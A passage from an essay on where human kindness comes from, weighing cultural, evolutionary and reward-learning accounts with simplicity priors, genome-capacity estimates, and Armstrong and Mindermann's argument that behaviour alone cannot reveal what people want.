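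Approval can't be the only mechanism, because women's reward areas responded even to compulsory transfers to a food bank, for which nobody could take credit. A culture could also train concern more directly, much as the 2025 experiments with a cartoon character did. If a community rewards its children for noticing when a guest is hungry, the guest's comfort will predict rewards for the children, and they may start to value that comfort. Approval could then get children to pay attention to guests, and sympathy could give them a reason to care.

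Some norms seem easier to acquire than others, which suggests that culture doesn't bypass inherited reward altogether. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people everywhere distinguish from an early age between breaking a convention and harming someone, and are strongly disposed to respond to suffering with concern. The encyclopedia adds that people might have used their intelligence to recognize a real difference between the two, so the pattern doesn't prove that an inherited circuit is responsible.

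### Concern for distant people and animals

Sacrifices for an animal, or for someone the helper will never see, are the hardest to explain. A famine on another continent doesn't directly trigger any inherited detector. The victims can't repay anyone, so people aren't helping in case they are repaid later. Norms that spread by helping one group defeat another don't obviously explain why people would feed the other group.

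If concern for strangers comes from reward circuitry that responds to cues, it should depend on how vivid the victims are, not on how many there are. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic gave people $5 and a chance to donate to a charity working in Africa. Those who read about one hungry girl, Rokia, gave an average of $2.38, while those who read statistics about millions of people gave $1.14. But Maximilian Maier and colleagues found no such difference in a much larger replication published in 2023. Their result weakens the popular claim that people respond more to one identified victim than to statistics about many.

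A survey from the early 1990s gives some evidence that people's willingness to help depends little on how many animals they would save. Respondents said how much they would pay to stop birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. They seem to have imagined a bird covered in oil and based their answer on how bad that felt. But they weren't spending real money, and may just have been naming what seemed a reasonable donation.

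Byrnes thinks a news report about a distant earthquake is several steps removed from the signals that drive sympathy, so he would expect it to affect people less than a victim in the same room would. But the circuit he proposes also responds to beliefs about absent victims, so someone who becomes convinced that fish feel pain could start to feel bad about fishing, even though fish don't cry or have facial expressions.

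Reasoning can extend sympathy without replacing it. Byrnes describes moral reasoning as trying out thoughts and noticing which ones seem good or bad. The principle that nobody should suffer seems good to most people, which he attributes mainly to sympathy and the wish for approval, with sympathy playing a large part. Once a person accepts the principle, she may apply it for consistency to fish, foreigners and people who haven't been born yet. The psychologist Paul Bloom has argued that people should rely on rational compassion rather than empathy. Byrnes agrees with most of his practical advice but thinks that rational compassion comes largely from empathy.

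The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view that gives reasoning a larger role. People may recognise that pointless suffering is bad and conclude that they should relieve it even in distant strangers, much as physicists reach beliefs about particles that their ancestors didn't need. On this view, the belief needs no evolutionary explanation beyond the one for intelligence. But most people would agree that distant suffering is bad, and few give up much to prevent it, so motivation has to explain why some people act on the belief and others don't.

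Approval could motivate people to help strangers when their friends admire them for it. It is a less convincing explanation for people who start helping before others approve. Benjamin Lay, a Quaker in eighteenth-century Pennsylvania, refused to eat meat and denounced slavery when many leading Quakers owned slaves. Neither position was a local norm, and the Quakers expelled him in 1738. They turned against the slave trade only twenty years later, shortly before he died.

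Lay's life doesn't support a purely intellectual explanation either. He had kept a shop in Barbados, where he saw starving slaves up close, so he had all the cues needed for sympathy. Quaker teaching also gave him the premise that all people are equal before God. Many other traders on the island saw the same starvation, went to church, and presumably had similar inherited circuits, but they found ways not to be troubled by the slaves' suffering.

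## What a preference for simpler explanations implies

The critic in the 2022 discussion thought the fine-tuning hypothesis was improbable even before considering the evidence. If only a few settings of the reward circuits produce people who care about each other, it seems very lucky that humans have one of them. How much this counts against the hypothesis depends on how likely natural selection was to produce one of those settings.

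### How a simplicity prior works

*A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) illustrates the preference for simple explanations with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people expect 10 next, but a formula with five adjustable numbers can produce the same four terms and then continue with 42 or any other number. Both rules fit the data perfectly, so the reason to expect 10 is that the rule producing it is simpler.

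A simplicity prior makes the preference exact:

P(h) ∝ 2^(−L(h))

P(h) is the probability of a hypothesis h before considering the evidence, and L(h) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that encodes it. Each extra bit halves the probability. If one theory takes 100 bits and its rival takes 110, the rival starts out 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less probable.

The length of a hypothesis depends on the programming language used to write it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain that switching languages changes any length by at most the number of bits one language needs to describe the other. That number is fixed for any two languages, but it can be arbitrarily large. Someone could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the whole fine-tuning hypothesis, and researchers have not agreed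 on what makes a language reasonable. Ordinary English is a poor guide to program length, because "a mother's love" takes three words and nobody knows how to program it. Nobody has written any theory of human kindness as a program, so a ten-bit difference between two such theories is only a rough estimate.

### The penalty for needing a rare setting

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 possible settings of the reward circuits produces people with prosocial values. Specifying a working setting then takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Under a rival hypothesis that half of all settings work, it takes one bit. The fine-tuning hypothesis therefore needs about 9 more bits, which makes it 500 times less probable than the rival before considering the evidence.

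The claim that few settings work is about as short as the claim that many do. The penalty comes from adding that humans have one of the few. A theory can specify the setting, which makes it ten bits longer, or leave the setting to chance, which makes the probability of kind people only 1 in 1,000. Penalizing a theory for both would count the same ten bits twice.

The penalty grows quickly with more settings. If twenty drives each had to fall within a particular tenth of its range, the penalty would be 20 × log₂ 10, or about 66 bits. The version proposed in the discussion, in which many short-term rewards offset one another, seems closer to this case. But these rewards can balance in many ways, since a stronger liking for faces might offset a stronger fear of strangers. Treating every drive as a separate requirement would therefore exaggerate the penalty.

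### What selection does to the penalty

These calculations assume that the setting is drawn at random. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people in an ancestral population has a working setting, that children inherit it unchanged, and that its carriers leave 1% more children than everyone else. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation, going from 1:999 to 999:1 in about 1,390 generations, or 35,000 years. By then, a person chosen at random almost certainly has a working setting, although still only 1 in 1,000 possible settings works.

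So the probability that matters is q, the probability that selection favoured working settings strongly and steadily enough. If it did, assume that it succeeded, and if it did not, assume a blind draw:

P(working setting) = q + (1 − q) / 1,000

| q | Probability of a working setting | Penalty in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 6.5 |
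| 0 | 0.001 | 10.0 |

Unless q is very small, the penalty is close to log₂(1/q) and hardly depends on how rare working settings are. Natural selection adds almost nothing to the theory's length, because every rival theory must include it to explain the rest of the body. The fine-tuning hypothesis must also include the claim that selection favoured kindness, and the objection can still weaken the hypothesis on that point.

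q should be high for care within families, because a baby whose parents lose interest dies. It could be much lower for kindness to strangers, since researchers disagree about whether war, reciprocity or anything else consistently favoured such kindness. The lower value matters only if kindness to strangers needed its own tuning. If that kindness is mostly feeling for family and neighbours extended to new people, the same settings produce both and there is no second penalty.

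Selection also weakens one argument for fine-tuning. If selection was strong, people would be kind whether 1 in 1,000 settings worked or half of them did, so the existence of kind people is almost no evidence about how many settings work. Finding out requires observing what happens when the settings change, as researchers did when they killed or stimulated neurons in mice.

### A comparison with the eye

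A theory on which animals have eyes isn't improbable just because hardly any arrangement of living cells can form an image. Selection could favour one improvement after another, since even a flat patch of light-sensitive cells helps an animal notice a shadow, and a patch at the bottom of a cup also lets it detect where the light is coming from.

These useful intermediate stages matter most when many settings have to be right. If twenty drives must each fall within a particular tenth of their range, only one combination in 10²⁰ works, and no human population would contain it by chance. Selection could reach it only if partly correct combinations were partly useful. This seems to be true of parental care. A mouse that keeps its pups warm but doesn't retrieve them presumably still saves some, and genetic crosses between deer mice and oldfield mice showed that nest building can change while licking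 and huddling stay the same. If nobody cared about anyone until all the rewards were right, selection couldn't favor partly correct combinations, and the full 66 bits would count.

The comparison between eyesight and kindness fails in other ways. Sharper sight nearly always benefits the animal that has it, but kindness benefits someone else first, so selection for it is less certain. Light also behaves as it always has, whereas a generous disposition that benefited an animal among trustworthy neighbours may stop doing so when the neighbours learn to exploit it.

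Perhaps the most important difference is in the evidence. Anatomists can measure how much a lens's shape can change before the image blurs. Nobody has made a comparable measurement for the strength of a child's response to smiles. The eye is evidence that selection can produce a finely adjusted organ, but not that the circuits for kindness are finely adjusted.

### Theories, genes and adult values

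A theory can be complex, and so can the genetic instructions for a reward circuit or the values of the adult who grows up with it. A simplicity prior penalises only the length of the theory, and a short theory can describe a process that produces something enormous. Zador gives the example of an instruction to find the network that plays the board game Go as well as possible. Given the rules, the instruction takes one line, but the network it specifies may contain millions of numbers.

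The theory that selection adjusted the rewards until children grew up caring for the people around them is a short theory of the same kind. If the strengths of the rewards follow from selection and the ancestral environment, they don't have to be listed separately, as they would in a theory that treats them as an unexplained coincidence.

Steven Byrnes has guessed at the other two lengths. He thinks a full description of the inherited reward circuitry would take maybe thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal sketch of a computer program), while a description of everything an adult likes and wants would take maybe millions or billions. An adult might like a particular brand of chocolate, a particular river, her neighbour and 5,000 other things, but she doesn't have a separate gene for each.

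Byrnes offered this guess partly as a correction to shard theory, which describes inherited rewards as crude. He thinks the circuitry is rather intricate, but far less so than the desires it helps to train. His figures cover hunger, pain and everything else as well as social drives, and nobody has written the lines out, so they indicate only a rough ratio. But that ratio is enough to show that, contrary to a common inference, the great complexity of adult values doesn't imply that genes contain a correspondingly long description of them or that evolution had to tune each one.

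### How much the genome could specify

The human genome has about 3 billion positions at two bits each, so it can hold about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Zador compares this capacity with the brain's wiring. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections. Naming the target of one connection takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so a complete list would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is some 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if it encoded nothing else.

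The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Its genome has ample room to specify each connection, and its wiring is largely the same from one animal to the next. In mammals, genes must instead specify rules for wiring. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size.

Most of the genome probably specifies nothing in particular. Biologists estimate the useful share by looking for *constraint*, meaning places where species differ less than they would by chance because selection has removed mutations. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, compared pairs of mammals and looked for unusually long stretches without inserted or deleted letters. They estimated that selection currently preserves 8.2% of the human genome (range 7.1% to 9.2%, or 220 to 286 million letters). Christmas, Kaplow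 and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals*, aligned the genomes of 240 species and found that at least 332 million letters, or 10.7% of the human genome, are under constraint.

Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, gives that second figure as 11.6%, which is higher only because he divides the same 332 million letters by a smaller genome. He puts the central estimate from the earlier study, which he also worked on, at 253 million letters. At two bits per letter, the two estimates come to about 63 and 83 megabytes. These are upper limits for the letters counted, because a position where two letters work equally well carries only one bit.

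If a line of Byrnes's pseudocode held 100 bits, 3,000 lines would take 300,000 bits, or about 38 kilobytes. That is less than a thousandth of the smaller estimate, so the genome has plenty of room for elaborate reward circuitry. The 38 kilobytes are more than the 10 kilobytes that selection would add in two million years at one bit per generation, but most of the circuitry is presumably far older than that.

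Nobody knows how much of the constrained DNA helps to build reward circuits. Christmas and colleagues could identify 101 million constrained letters individually, but half of them had no known function in the main catalogue of DNA functions. The DNA under constraint also changes over time. Rands and colleagues estimated that only 2.2% of the human genome has stayed under constraint in both humans and mice since their lineages separated. Genes for proteins have been very stable, but evolution has replaced much of the DNA that controls when and where cells use them. A circuit that works similarly in both species may therefore depend partly on different DNA.

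A count of DNA letters also leaves out how genes are controlled. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* describes how hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, of DNA segments called enhancers help switch about 20,000 genes on and off. Each gene may respond to many enhancers, and one enhancer may affect several genes. Probably no stretch of DNA affects only the strength of sympathy. A mutation that improved one drive could harm another, which would make close tuning harder than the number of bits suggests. Cells also respond to signals from their surroundings, so some of the information in a finished brain did not come from the genome.

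### Short instructions for complicated abilities

Zador later helped test how much innate ability a small genome can encode. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) trained an artificial neural network with about 600,000 connections to recognise handwritten digits. A much smaller network, with about 2,000 adjustable numbers, learned to generate those connections' strengths from labels on the neurons. The generated network recognised 94% of digits without any training, compared with 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing. When the researchers compressed the instructions more than 1,000-fold, the generated network still recognised 79%.

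So a short description can produce a detailed innate ability. In a simple model of evolution, where better recognition meant a better chance of survival, individuals born with the ability took several dozen generations to replace those that had to learn it. But compression did not make the ability more general. A network that had inherited its skill with digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than one that started from scratch. In a more complex test, inheriting the early layers of a network trained on photographs helped a new network learn to read house numbers, but inheriting the last layers made it do worse. Likewise, a short set of genetic instructions for kindness would not guarantee that the kindness carried over to new circumstances.

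Zador concludes that most animal behaviour is innate, although he thinks humans spend unusually long learning. Byrnes gives learning a much larger role. Both accept that the genome is too small to specify each of the brain's connections, so its size doesn't settle their disagreement. That limit rules out an inherited list of everyone a person will love, which no serious account proposes, but it is compatible with a dedicated sympathy circuit, a few crude rewards, or neither.

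### Weighing simplicity against fit

An account that starts out more probable can still lose if it predicts the evidence badly. Bayes' rule gives the exchange rate:

odds after the evidence = 2^(bits saved) × P(evidence | simpler account) / P(evidence | longer account)

Suppose an account of kindness as a pure by-product of learning is ten bits shorter than one that adds an inherited circuit for care, so it starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 in its favour. Suppose also that the probability of people still caring about their sisters after decades is 1% under the by-product account and 50% under the circuit account, and that the same probabilities apply to a second observation, that deer mice raised by another species still behave like their own species. If the observations are independent, each divides the odds by 50, so together they divide them by 2,500. The circuit account ends up ahead by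 about 2.4 to 1.

The numbers are invented, but they show how little evidence it takes to overcome a ten-bit advantage. They are also less favorable to the by-product account than Beren Millidge would be, since he allows that evolution may have strengthened empathy once learning produced it. The more his account relies on that strengthening, the smaller its ten-bit advantage becomes.

| Account | What it adds to ordinary learning | What it explains well | What it explains badly |
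|---|---|---|---|
| By-product of learning alone | Almost nothing | Wincing at someone else's injury | Concern that lasts for decades; inherited differences in parental care |
| Norms learned from culture | A motive to follow norms | Differences in generosity between societies | Parental care in mice; people who know the norms but don't care |
| Crude rewards and learning | A few inherited detectors and drives | Imprinting; care for adopted children | Honest help where flattery would earn the same smile |
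| Byrnes's sympathy circuit | Predictors, a gate and a friend-or-enemy setting | Sympathy for absent people; enjoyment of an enemy's pain | Little so far, partly because it allows so many outcomes |
| Many closely balanced rewards | Narrow limits on the strength of each reward | Weak and strong stimulation of the same neurons in mice producing grooming and killing | Family love across people with different genes, brains and surroundings |

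These accounts can overlap, and the last adds a claim to the two above it. A theory with inherited circuits can leave open how precise they are, or it can add that they must be very precise. The version with the added claim can never be more probable than the version without it, because there are fewer ways for it to be true. This holds before and after any evidence, so even given evidence that inherited circuits cause care, fine-tuning is no more probable than the claim that leaves their precision open.

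The entry for Byrnes supports his theory less than it appears to, because the theory can fit almost any case of indifference. A theory that spreads its probability evenly over eight possible results loses three bits whichever one occurs, the same penalty it would get for being three bits longer. The formula that could continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with any number has the same fault. Byrnes's proposal about where the neurons are and which signals they respond to rules out many more possible results, so it would deserve much more credit if it turned out to be right.

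Culture does badly in the table only when it is treated as a complete explanation. Most researchers who emphasise culture also assume that people inherit capacities for learning and following norms. This assumption makes their theory longer, but the theory then fits the evidence much better.

### Whether one ultimate desire is simpler than several

Philosophers have used simplicity to argue that nobody is a psychological altruist. An *ultimate desire* is a desire for something for its own sake, while an *instrumental desire* is a desire for something because it leads to something else. *Psychological egoism* holds that all ultimate desires are self-interested, and *hedonism* is the version that says people ultimately want only pleasure and the absence of pain. These philosophers argue that if the desire for pleasure can explain why a father gets up when his daughter cries, we don't need to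 add a separate concern for her welfare.

The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson replied in their 1998 book *Unto Others* that hedonism assumes fewer ultimate desires only by adding other complications. A father who cares about his daughter for her own sake needs to believe that she needs help. A hedonist father must also feel bad when she is in trouble, or expect to, and believe that helping will prevent or end the feeling. The feeling must also be strong enough that her welfare matters more to him than ice cream or a massage.

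The hedonist explanation does not seem simpler once we count beliefs as well as desires. If someone cares about five people as well as his own pleasure, he has six ultimate desires. The hedonist explanation gives him one ultimate desire and five beliefs about how helping each person affects his pleasure, which also makes six. Perhaps a single general belief could cover all five people, but so could a single general desire that those close to him do well.

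Sober and Wilson went further and argued that natural selection would probably have favoured altruistic desires because they are more reliable. Stich (2006) rejects this conclusion in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*. He argues that producing the right amount of distress may be difficult, but evolution managed it for fear, which has to be far stronger at the sight of a tiger than at the thought of a stubbed toe. Edouard Machery pointed out to Stich that altruistic desires raise a similar problem, because a desire to help one's child must usually win against other ultimate desires. Sober and Wilson also argued that two motives are safer than one. Stich answers that backups use resources and that evolution often does without them, as it did for the heart and liver.

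Stich takes another of their arguments more seriously. If a hedonist father helps his daughter and doesn't feel better, he may learn that helping doesn't work and stop. A father with an ultimate desire to help her would not stop for that reason. But Stich thinks evolution could have protected the hedonist's belief by making it something other than an ordinary belief. People follow rules of grammar they cannot state, and learning a mistaken theory of grammar doesn't change how they speak. If "I will feel bad unless I help my child" were fixed in the brain in a similar way, disappointing experiences would not remove it.

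Stich claims only that the evolutionary argument fails to show that parents aren't hedonists. His reply seems right about reliability, but it further weakens the simplicity argument for egoism, because a hedonism with a special, unrevisable belief about children is no longer the simple theory that made egoism attractive. Sober and Wilson also face a difficulty, since they think hedonists can reinterpret any psychological evidence. If there were a general way to turn every altruistic mechanism into an equally effective hedonistic one, natural selection would not favor either one.

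The reward explanation of kindness can avoid this dispute. Some philosophers distinguish the hedonist view that people ultimately want only pleasure from the hedonist view that desires last only if they are associated with pleasure. On the second view, a woman can want her brother to recover for his own sake, even if that desire would fade without any association with pleasure. Byrnes holds something similar about reward. If so, one simple learning process can maintain thousands of ultimate desires, and its simplicity is no evidence that people have only one ultimate desire.

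### Why behaviour and simplicity cannot reveal what people want

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result concerns a related hope, that someone could work out what people want by finding the simplest explanation of what they do. They were thinking of AI systems that learn human preferences by watching people. People make mistakes, so an observer has to infer both what a person wants and how she turns her wants into actions:

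p(R) = π

Here π is the person's behaviour in every possible situation, and R scores how much she wants each outcome. Armstrong and Mindermann call R a reward function, but it describes her preferences, not the reward signal in her brain. The *planner*, p, turns preferences into behaviour and includes all her biases.

Suppose that Nadia always brings ice when Tom is hurt. The natural explanation is that she wants Tom to feel better and is reasonably good at getting what she wants. But at least four others fit her behaviour perfectly:

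| Her preferences | Her planner |
|---|---|
| She wants Tom to suffer | Chooses what serves her preferences badly, to exactly the extent that the natural planner serves them well |
| She wants nothing | Produces her actual behaviour whatever she wants |
| She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment | Always does what she most wants at that moment |
| She wants not to do what she does | Always does what she least wants at that moment |

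A preference for simpler explanations does not rule out these four. The first reverses both parts of the natural explanation, which adds only a few bits in any reasonable language. The other three can each start from a description of Nadia's behaviour and add a short instruction. Every correct explanation must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than these three. Armstrong and Mindermann prove both results for languages in which such operations are short.

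They conjecture, but do not prove, that the natural explanation is longer than the strange ones, and they give several reasons. A full account of someone's biases would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for chocolate, and why it affects her less when she buys wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. A description of what Nadia really wants therefore seems to contain many details that her behaviour doesn't determine. The conjecture is plausible, but the proof about reversed preferences is enough to cause a problem here, because it means simplicity cannot distinguish sympathy from spite.

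People nevertheless judge each other's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. One such assumption is that people who want only to end their own distress will usually leave when leaving is easy. Daniel Batson's experiments with Elaine and the electric shocks depend on it. The assumption is sensible, but neither the students' behaviour nor a preference for simpler explanations could establish it.

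Armstrong and Mindermann object to using evolution to supply the missing assumption. An observer could treat people as rational for the ancestral environment and infer what they want from what would have worked there. But this would make human goals roughly the same as evolution's, and they are not. For example, a couple who use contraception and dote on their adopted daughter are not trying and failing to have more descendants.

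The result concerns only behaviour, but researchers can also look inside the brain. If Nadia's reward neurons became active when Tom's pain stopped, and a drug that blocked this signal gradually made her less willing to help him, it would be strange to insist that she wanted him to suffer but was bad at making it happen. An observer would still need some idea of what makes a brain state a desire, but would no longer have to choose between explanations that differ only in reversing both Nadia's goal and her pursuit of it.
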